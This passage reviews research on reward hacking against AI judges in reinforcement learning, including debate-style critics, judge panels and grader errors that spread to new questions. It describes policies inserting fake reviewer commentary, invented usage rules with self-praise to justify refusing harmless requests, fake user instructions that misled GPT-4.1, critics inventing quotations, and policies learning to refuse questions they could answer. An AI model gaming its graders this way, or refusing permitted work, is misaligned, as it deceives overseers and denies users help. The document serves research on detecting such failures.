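If the lead alone determined how long a judge resisted wrong answers, the first judge in each comparison should have resisted at least as long as the second. In both comparisons, the first judge started accepting wrong answers sooner and ended up accepting more of them, so the lead can't be the only factor.

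The full set of pairings is less decisive. The final fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap, where the interval included zero. For speed, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings can't separate the two explanations statistically. This is difficult because the gap is calculated by putting the judge's AUC on another scale and subtracting a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies.

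The design also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that worries people most. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5 per cent, compared with 61 per cent). The policy exploited this judge about as fast as one its own size.

Stronger judges did not improve accuracy much in these short runs. No pairing of policy and judge raised average accuracy on the held-out problems by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so it did improve less when trained on the judge. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

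Most of the accepted errors were ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. Of 220 wrongly accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 first went wrong in the plan for solving the problem, 54 in the arithmetic and 28 in reading the question. There were no empty answers or special phrases that trick the judge, so a simple filter would have had nothing to remove.

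A judge's size is a poor guide to its strength across model families. With the smaller policy, the final fooled fraction for judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Raychev and colleagues, however, found that larger judges trained better story-writing policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Their results also suggest that accuracy on a fixed set of answers is an imperfect guide. Judges that reasoned before choosing a story were more accurate on labelled pairs than judges that answered directly, but they produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning may not be the cause. Wang's result may not extend to judges with special training, because Wang's judges had none and the fine-tuned judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness* became easier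 to exploit as it became more accurate.

### Adding a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a different remedy with much more capable models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

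In the ordinary runs, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. Accuracy on held-out problems rose at first, unlike in Zhou's and Wang's experiments, and peaked at 72.6 per cent. It then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

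The policy also learnt to add commentary to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such commentary by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all of them did by 60 per cent. In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, the secretary always types the top one, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy wrongly assumed that the ninth letter must be typed first after lunch and answered 128, when the correct count is 704. It then added imaginary reviews, including "Bob can't find flaws" (its prompt had told it to expect a critic called Bob), and the judge accepted the answer.

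The remedy was to add a real critic. The same model wrote a solution as the solver and then, with a different prompt, a critique of it as the critic. The judge read both before voting. If the solver earned a reward of *r*, the critic earned 1 − *r*, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected the solution. The critic exists only to improve the training reward, and users of the finished model would see only the solver's answer.

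With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 per cent, of the difference.

That 45 per cent is less certain than it looks, because it is one small difference divided by another and the upper figure comes from a single run. The other two figures are pooled from three ordinary runs and four runs with a critic. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. I find no reason to doubt the direction of that result, but the runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in exploitation could come from this gentler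 training, and an ordinary run at the lower rate would show how much.

The critic also tried to exploit the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the critic's habits included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a supposedly catastrophic flaw. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore set a limit of between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised critiques that exceeded it. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but the limit may also stop it from explaining a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward always favoured objections.

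When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster, and critics invented quotations from the solutions they were attacking. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the ordinary judge and one critique. Policies were quicker to exploit a judge that compared two solutions than one that marked a single solution. Critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic.

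*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that critics can help even without training, but only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks their claims instead of repeating them. Three of the five pairings tested met both conditions, and only those three showed a benefit. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, which suggests that their value in Kenton and colleagues' experiment depended on the weakened judge or on the training.

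### Would any fixed judge fail?

A single policy trained on the judge's rewards learnt to exploit the judge in every set-up the DeepMind team tried. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training prevents it.

Wang's results are consistent with this, since judges in all 12 pairings accepted more wrong answers at the end than at the start. One reason may be that a trick that persuades a judge can work on many questions, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. An experiment by Kenton and colleagues with only a fifth of the training problems suggests this. Policies trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had trained on, while policies trained on the judge kept more of their reward on new problems.

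But policies have not learned to exploit every fixed grader. Kenton and colleagues report no comparable exploitation of their fixed answer key, although a policy can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Zhou's fixed judge that solved problems before grading accepted no wrong answers. Even Zhou's ordinary method did not always fail. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

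A defender of the hypothesis could argue that these runs were too short to count as strong optimisation, and two rounds of DPO are certainly a mild test. But the same argument can be made whenever a policy fails to exploit its grader, so the hypothesis can't be tested until someone specifies how much optimisation is enough. Lyu and colleagues' work on exposure showed that the outcome also depends on whether the policy ever produces answers that the judge would wrongly accept. The experiments support the narrower claim that a fixed language model which reads a finished solution and gives a verdict is usually exploitable with ordinary amounts of training, especially when the policy often gets the problems wrong.

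The judge's main weakness may not be that it is fixed. It was also fixed in the debate runs, but it did better there than in the ordinary runs because it could read a critic's objections. The critic then exploited some of the same judge's weaknesses when arguing against solutions.

### What a second judge would have noticed

Zhou gave the 4B policy's answers from before and after training to held-out judges to see how far the errors were specific to the training grader. The last column below is calculated from Zhou's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. It gives the approximate improvement each judge would have reported for a policy whose accuracy had not improved.

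| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training grader) | 65% | 91% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 19 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 15 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 5 points |

The result of a swap depends heavily on the new judge. Switching to Llama would have shown that 15 of the 20 points were specific to the training grader, compared with 8 for Gemma and only 1 for Qwen3-8B. In each case, the remaining points would have looked like improvement in the policy, although the answer key shows that none of it was real. Zhou calls these errors a shared blind spot, which fits Gemma and the larger Qwen models well but Llama only in part.

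Requiring several judges to agree did not solve the problem. After training, a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma still unanimously accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou's mathematical explanation is that if each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, an answer that looks plausible enough will persuade them all. Any voting rule that accepts unanimously approved answers will then accept it.

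When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was outside the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent. Having to satisfy several judges at once seems to push a policy towards the errors they share, so training on a panel can make judges outside it less useful as checks.

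The strength of the training grader may also matter. Wang gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge the wrong answers that had persuaded Qwen judges. Answers that had persuaded the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly worked on Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. Answers that had persuaded the 3B and 7B judges worked better, at 0.07 to 0.36, though a few of the 7B judge's supposed errors were correct answers that Wang's scoring program had misread. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern without any training against judges: models that are more accurate, or that share a developer or base architecture, agree more often when they are wrong. Replacing a weak training grader with a strong one may therefore leave fewer errors to exploit but make the remaining ones harder for another judge to notice.

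A large drop under a new judge is good evidence that a policy has fitted its old one, but a small drop is much weaker evidence that the policy has improved, particularly if both judges work in the same way. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful held-out judge instead. But Qwen3-14B, three and a half times the size of Zhou's 4B training grader, still accepted 77 per cent of the wrong answers. The 4B model rejected nearly all of them when it had to solve the problems itself.

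## Invented refusals that also fooled judges outside training

The larger judges in Zhou's experiment overstated the policy's improvement, but by less than the training grader did. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, found a worse case, in which a judge far larger than the training grader reported a steep improvement in a policy that had stopped doing what users asked. They discovered this by reading the policy's outputs.

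### Small judges trained on a larger judge's marks

Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a large model in place of human opinion. Their model was GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. It scored about 164,000 answers to general prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. These small judges then graded policies built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B during training. The policies trained on other prompts for up to 1,200 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

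The training judges were of two kinds, direct and reasoning. The direct judge learnt only to output the mark. The reasoning judge first learnt to imitate the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had written before each mark, a step called distillation. It was then trained with GRPO, with a higher reward the closer its mark was to GPT-OSS-120B's. This second stage mainly fixed the judge's garbled output, which had occurred 5 to 10 per cent of the time.

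Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to check whether an answer had been crafted to win a high mark and, if so, to treat it as very poor. They added this rule to the grading prompt because policies in their preliminary runs had written such answers.

### The check caught one kind of policy and missed the other

The check worked with direct judges. Most policies eventually earned the top mark of 9 from their training judge, while GPT-OSS-120B's marks fell. Larger direct judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, tried at four strengths.

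With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training judge's marks again rose almost to the maximum, but this time GPT-OSS-120B's marks rose too. They climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. (With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, they still declined late in training.)

Yang and colleagues test for reward hacking by checking whether the training score rises while a stronger judge's score falls. By that test, the policies trained on the two larger reasoning judges showed no reward hacking. But the test would miss a policy that learned to exploit a flaw both judges share, because both scores would rise together. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove a divergence between the scores, which is true of a judge that is always half a mark too generous but not of a shared flaw that the policy learns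 to exploit.

### What the policy had learnt to write

One held-out prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. After 1,100 steps with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy replied that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response and a note that the response had "correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives". It next invented usage rules that banned essays, texts of any specified length and questions about which habits to change. For the rest of the output, it kept repeating that the request broke these rules.

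A bare refusal of such a harmless request would look like a poor answer, but the invented rules make the refusal look required. The false ending makes the rules and the praise look as if they came from someone other than the policy. This worked on GPT-OSS-120B, which treated the ban on essays as real in its written reasoning, concluded that the refusal was correct, found "no adversarial content" and gave the answer a score of 9.

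Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They then changed the format, content and structure of GPT-OSS-120B's grading prompt and added rules aimed at this trick, including in the system prompt, which OpenAI trains the model to prioritize. The model still didn't detect the trick.

### GPT-4.1 as the judge

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative writing prompts and o3-mini for 500 hard prompts, most of which are technical. The scores below are style-adjusted win rates, in per cent.

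| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, single-answer reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

GPT-4.1 therefore ranked an 8-billion-parameter model that had learnt to refuse above its own creative writing. Liu and colleagues don't give a score for the original Llama-3.1-8B, so the last row offers a rough comparison, showing how a much larger related model scores with honest answers. Their Qwen policies did less well on the benchmark, so the evidence that these tricks work on GPT-4.1 comes from policies built on one model.

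The pairwise policy in the second row was trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers two at a time. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Comparing pairs took about six times as long as marking single answers, so the researchers ran it only on a small scale. The policy learnt a different trick, answering the question and then rewriting it.

One prompt asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then added fake user instructions with new demands, including two exact headings and "done" as the last word. It repeated the script in that form, praised it, and closed with dozens of lines such as "END OF FILE". GPT-4.1 mistook these demands for the user's and marked down o3-mini's script for ignoring them. The policy's script probably wouldn't run, because it calls a screenshot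 function that doesn't appear to exist in MoviePy, the video library it uses. Without the adjustment for style, this policy won 99.2 per cent of the creative writing comparisons and 97.2 per cent of those on hard prompts.

On hard prompts, the benchmark requires GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging, much like the remedy that worked for Zhou in mathematics. It didn't help in this example, because GPT-4.1's "own" answer was the policy's script, including the invented headings and the final "done". GPT-4.1 could see both candidates while it wrote, so the policy had been able to change the question GPT-4.1 was answering. A judge that writes its answer before seeing the candidates should be harder to fool in this way, but Liu and colleagues didn't try one.

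*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) had already shown that such benchmarks were easy to cheat. A single fixed text, unrelated to the questions, scored 83.0 on an earlier version of Arena-Hard. Researchers had designed that text to fool the judge, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies learned their tricks from the rewards given by small judges and never trained on a verdict from GPT-4.1.

### Which judges hid the problem

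The check may have failed partly because the training judges had learnt from GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that did the checking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the direct judges learnt from its marks too, and the check exposed their policies. Liu and colleagues narrowed the explanation down by varying the training judge in several ways. In the table, agreement is how closely a judge's marks matched GPT-OSS-120B's on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

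| Training judge | Agreement | Policies as marked by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics by GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking, worse than at medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
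| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | High marks |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | High marks |

A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers did not predict the outcome of training. The judge with rubrics agreed with GPT-OSS-120B most closely, yet the check still exposed its policies. The two 4B reasoning judges were less than a point apart in agreement, but only the distilled one produced policies that GPT-OSS-120B marked highly. The length of the reasoning also mattered. It averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Training with an ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had not been fine-tuned as a judge improved GPT-OSS-120B's marks only slightly.

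The contrast was the same with pairwise grading. The policy trained on a direct pairwise judge showed severe reward hacking, while the one trained on a distilled reasoning judge did well when graded by GPT-OSS-120B.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge is more effective when it has access to the larger judge's reasoning. They measure effectiveness by how well the resulting policies score with GPT-OSS-120B, but the policy whose outputs they describe scored well by fooling GPT-OSS-120B. The results therefore also support the explanation that a judge that imitates another's reasoning picks up its weaknesses, such as a readiness to believe rules that appear inside the answer, so a policy that learns to exploit the imitating judge can also exploit the original.

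Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found something similar in models that write answers. They trained "student" models on text by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both models judge the students. On average, each judge's win rate for its own student was 23.6 per cent above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. When the students learnt from the two models' preferences between pairs of answers, the excess was only 5.2 per cent. Students seem to pick up far more of what a judge favours from its text than from its verdicts. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no bias towards their own students when compared with each other.

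Other results also suggest that neither GRPO nor reasoning is enough to align a small judge's errors with a larger one's. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small open models as judges with GRPO, the average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Raychev and colleagues got worse story-writing policies from reasoning judges that were also trained with GRPO, though a follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

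A direct test would be to distil a training judge from another model's reasoning and keep GPT-OSS-120B as the check. If GPT-OSS-120B still gave the refusals high marks, inherited blind spots would not be the main reason for their success.

### Why GPT-4.1 was fooled as well

GPT-4.1's verdicts are harder to attribute to inherited blind spots, because no training judge had learnt from it. But it comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer share more errors. A judge from another company might still have done no better, since frontier judges from different companies shared many errors in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Arena-Hard-V2 also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more stable, and they report no verdicts from Gemini.

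Judges from different companies are more lenient towards refusals than human users are. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. Ethical refusals won 8 per cent of their comparisons when users decided, 31 per cent when GPT-4o did and 27 per cent when Meta's Llama 3 70B did, partly because users declared more ties. After adjustment for length and other features, an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

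So both judges still preferred ordinary answers, and leniency alone could hardly produce a win rate of 90 per cent. The invented rules and the self-praise presumably explain much of that rate.

It's also possible that the reasoning judges rejected weaker tricks and left the policy with ones that work on strong judges in general, as Wang's results in mathematics suggest. This would explain the slow start, because such tricks are harder to find, and why longer reasoning by the training judge led to higher marks from GPT-OSS-120B. This explanation is compatible with inherited blind spots, and the study can't separate the two. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did expose reward hacking, but in policies trained against a much weaker grader.

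### What no score revealed

The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 all rated the refusing policy highly, so a developer could not have learned from their scores that it no longer wrote essays. Reading one output would have revealed this, as would reading GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning about the essay on habits, which described the answer as a refusal. The problem was easier to detect than the one in CHERRL, which showed only across many answers. Counting refusals at each checkpoint would also have worked, if someone had thought to include refusals of harmless requests. The sudden rise after step 700 was a good reason to investigate.

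Liu and colleagues give no such count, so it's unclear when the refusals began or whether the slow gains before step 700 were real. They attribute the strategy to policies trained on reasoning judges in general, but they describe reading outputs in bulk from only one policy, and they don't report repeating any run.

They also collected no human ratings. Ratings would add little for the essay on habits, since the user asked for 350 words and received no essay, and Pasch's figures suggest that people would be much harsher than the judges were. They would be more useful for the pairwise policy, whose output contains an attempt at the script, and for the policies at around step 600, which may have been better than the models they started from.

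## What a judge's errors teach about questions outside training

Liu and colleagues' policy refused harmless requests that were not in its training data, so the exploit also worked on new prompts. But a policy can also learn to exploit a grader's error on its training questions and behave no differently on others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance worked out which errors carry over to new questions. The Llama model that gave up most of a category of capitals comes from this study.

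### Answering or saying "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in 814 runs. The model read a short factual question and replied with a few words or "I don't know". The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected the answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader accepts an answer with probability *p*, the average reward for answering is *p*, so answering is better than "I don't know" only when *p* is above one half.

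Each run used 750 training questions from one of three public sets (PopQA, TriviaQA and NQ-open), and the policy saw each question about five times. A penalty kept the policy close to the untrained model. The researchers then tested it on about 750 other questions.

The graders included an answer key and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which were given the question and the answer but no reference answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also graded without a reference. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small judges, also served as a separate grader with the reference answer in its prompt. To establish causes, the researchers also built artificial graders with errors placed by hand.

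Each small judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained against it learnt to answer almost everything. Telling the judge to say Yes only when certain made little difference. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted a chosen share of the untrained model's answers. At the strictest setting, where that share was 35 per cent, the Qwen judge had to be about 98 per cent sure of a Llama answer to accept it. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it was only 96 per cent sure.

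Any judge this strict must reject some right answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share *A* of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − *A*/ρ of the right ones. About 83 per cent of Llama's answers on PopQA were right, so a judge that accepts 35 per cent must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58 per cent, of the right answers. The judge's own leanings determine which right answers it rejects.

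### Errors about single answers

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy usually learnt that answer for that question only. Judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

The result was even clearer with an artificial grader that accepted 35 per cent of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a policy could detect. After a policy was trained against it, the grader accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the policy's wrong answers on training questions but only 35 to 36 per cent on new ones, which is what chance would give. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted, mainly by seeing the same questions repeatedly. Extra training steps without extra repetition had little effect.

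In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found something similar in programming. Zhang trained models on the same Python tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred generated ones. The original tests let some wrong programs through every time, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, the two groups of models ended only 0.20 points apart. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so the result is weak evidence about longer runs or more capable models.

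Wrongly accepted answers can still be harmful in other settings. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the judge also accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers to test questions. The difference is probably that Zhou's policy wrote out solutions, whereas an answer of a few words leaves little room for persuasion. A way of writing that makes one wrong solution look plausible can do the same for another.

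A grader's correct verdicts carried over to new questions just as poorly. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a baseline built from the untrained model. They sampled 32 answers to every question and substituted "I don't know" where the samples agreed least, as often as the trained policy said it. On a scale where a perfect score is 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those whose judge saw the reference scored 1.0 above it, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Training on the graders' verdicts corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

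Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, reached a compatible result with another training method. The untrained models would have wrongly answered 84.3 per cent of the questions that the trained models declined. A confidence measure based on how much the untrained models' sampled answers differed in meaning did about as well, at 84.6 per cent. But training improved these models' answers more than it improved those of Yue and Vance's policies. The penalty for moving away from the untrained model may have limited the improvement in Yue and Vance's runs.

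### Twelve verdicts on former capitals

The judges' doubts about a whole kind of question had a much larger effect. To measure this effect, Yue and Vance wrote questions about the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and 65 present-day states. None of these questions appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones.

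At the 35 per cent cut, four of the small judges accepted 13 to 45 per cent of the models' correct answers about former states and 54 to 92 per cent of those about present-day ones. After training with these judges, Llama refused to name 89 to 98 per cent of the capitals it had known for former states, but only 1 to 6 per cent of those it had known for present-day states. Qwen refused to name 53 to 82 per cent of the capitals of former states.

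Strict grading alone causes part of this loss. When the researchers graded with the answer key but rejected some right answers at random, until the policies said "I don't know" about as often, Llama still refused 50 per cent of the questions about former capitals and Qwen 19 per cent. To measure what the judges' verdicts on former states added, the researchers needed to change only those verdicts.

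The PopQA training set contained twelve former capitals that the untrained model answered correctly. The researchers built a grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand. Llama refused 5 per cent of the unseen former capitals it knew when all twelve were accepted (0, 1 and 13 per cent in three runs), and 90 per cent when all twelve were rejected (79, 93 and 100 per cent in three runs).

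This is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts caused the loss. The same test at the 35 per cent cut gives slightly weaker evidence. Llama refused 85 per cent of the former capitals after four rejections, but it had already refused 31 per cent after none (9 per cent in one run and 54 per cent in the other).

Results with real judges were less predictable at the milder cut. Llama refused 42 per cent of the former capitals with the Qwen judge and 38 per cent with the Mistral judge, and individual runs ranged from 10 to 68 per cent. It refused only 3 per cent with the Gemma judge and 7 per cent with the OLMo judge.

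The policies also learnt a broader rule than "refuse former states". In an earlier test, policies trained with the strict Qwen judge refused to name the capitals of many little-known places that still exist. They seem to have learnt to name a capital only if the place is a familiar country.

Much the same happened with questions of the form "In what country is X?", where the judges often rejected right answers at the 35 per cent cut. The researchers tested the trained policies on new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly and consistently before training. Policies trained with the judges refused 83 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent for policies trained with equally strict random rejections and 3 per cent for those trained with the answer key. At the milder cut, training with the judges caused no more refusals than training with random rejections.

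### Why the policy goes further than its judge

A policy can learn to refuse nearly all questions of a certain kind even when its judge would accept some of the right answers. At the 35 per cent cut, the OLMo judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The policy trained with that judge refused 89 per cent of the questions about former states and 5 per cent of those about present-day states. Across the four judges, Llama refused to give 62 to 95 per cent of the former capitals that its judge would have accepted.

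The reward partly explains this. The policy has no verdict on a new question, so it must rely on features of the question, such as its kind. Suppose it has learned only how often the judge accepts right answers to each kind. With the OLMo judge, answering a question about a former state earns 0.16 on average and answering one about a present-day state earns 0.54, while "I don't know" earns 0.5 for both. The best policy would then refuse every question about a former state and answer every question about a present-day one, even though the judge accepts some right answers about former states and rejects nearly half of those about present-day states.

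This arithmetic explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Yue and Vance tested a rule based on expected reward, but it did not explain the differences between judges. Qwen was also less extreme than Llama and usually refused a smaller share of former capitals than its judge rejected.

The policy can do all of this without beliefs about its grader, so it has learnt a rule in the sense used earlier.

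### The knowledge is still there

A policy that replies "I don't know" might no longer be able to produce the answer. To check, the researchers blocked the words that begin a refusal during generation, forcing a different reply. After training with the four judges at the 35 per cent cut, Llama gave the right capital for 95 per cent of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen for 90 per cent. Llama again answered "Rome" for the Roman Empire and "Belgrade" for Yugoslavia.

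Qwen did worse in four runs graded by the answer key on NQ-open, where it ended up saying "I don't know" to nearly every question. When forced to answer, it was right on 4 per cent of new questions, compared with 26 per cent before training. This was partly because the answer key matched answers against short strings and rejected more than a third of the right ones. The rejected answers came from all kinds of question, and the policies learnt to refuse questions of every kind.

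### What accuracy and abstention rates miss

A developer who monitored only the overall numbers could easily miss the loss of a category. At the 35 per cent cut, policies trained with the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and those trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. Training with the judges shifted refusals from some kinds of question to others without adding to the total.

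Refusing a small category of questions also has little effect on the overall abstention rate. Only 11 of the 750 questions in the ordinary PopQA test were about former capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would raise the rate by 1.5 percentage points. In the experiment with the twelve verdicts, the policies that had lost the category said "I don't know" slightly less often overall (6 per cent of questions, against 8). Their reward was nearly 3 points lower when recalculated with the answer key, so a developer who had the key would have had some warning.

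Using a different judge would not help much here, because "I don't know" earns 0.5 from every grader. Counting refusals by kind of question would reveal the loss, if the questions are grouped into the right kinds. *Checking the Checkers* also recommends reporting results by category.

Yue and Vance also suggest a check before training, in which the developer takes the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counts how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. For Llama at the 35 per cent cut, these counts ranked ten kinds of question fairly well by how often the policies later refused them (rank correlation 0.65). At the milder cut, which a developer would be more likely to choose, the correlation was only 0.14.

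### Form carries over as well

The form of an answer does not depend on the question, so a policy can use a rewarded form on any question. The researchers built a grader that accepted most wrong answers of five words or more. In all 8 runs, the policies gave longer answers to new questions. This suggests that a length preference like those Fein and colleagues measured would affect answers well beyond the training prompts.

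The next table compares different errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means that none of the effect carried over, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Error in the grader | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers with no detectable pattern | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers, as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
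| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Wrong answers that all the judges accepted carried over to new questions about three times as well as those that only one judge accepted. Half to two thirds of the shared part came from the form of the answer and the kind of question. This makes changing judges a less reliable way to catch errors, because the errors that spread to new questions are more likely to be ones the judges share.

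In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) also found that the pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their number. They trained models on arithmetic problems that never repeated, so memorising answers could not help. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the grader accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model opened its answers with that word, still reasoned mostly correctly, and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation Python code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

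A judge's preference for a certain form of answer can sometimes make a model more accurate. With the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Yue and Vance read fourteen of these answers and found that most were real corrections, though their check had been too lenient on a few. At the other extreme, a smaller Granite model, trained without the penalty for moving away from its starting point, gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, and its judge accepted it.

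### A majority vote of five judges

If the judges made different errors, a majority vote should cancel many of them. The researchers trained policies against a majority vote of the five small judges, set to accept 35 per cent of answers. Qwen still refused 85 per cent of the questions about former capitals that it had previously answered correctly, and Llama refused 95 per cent.

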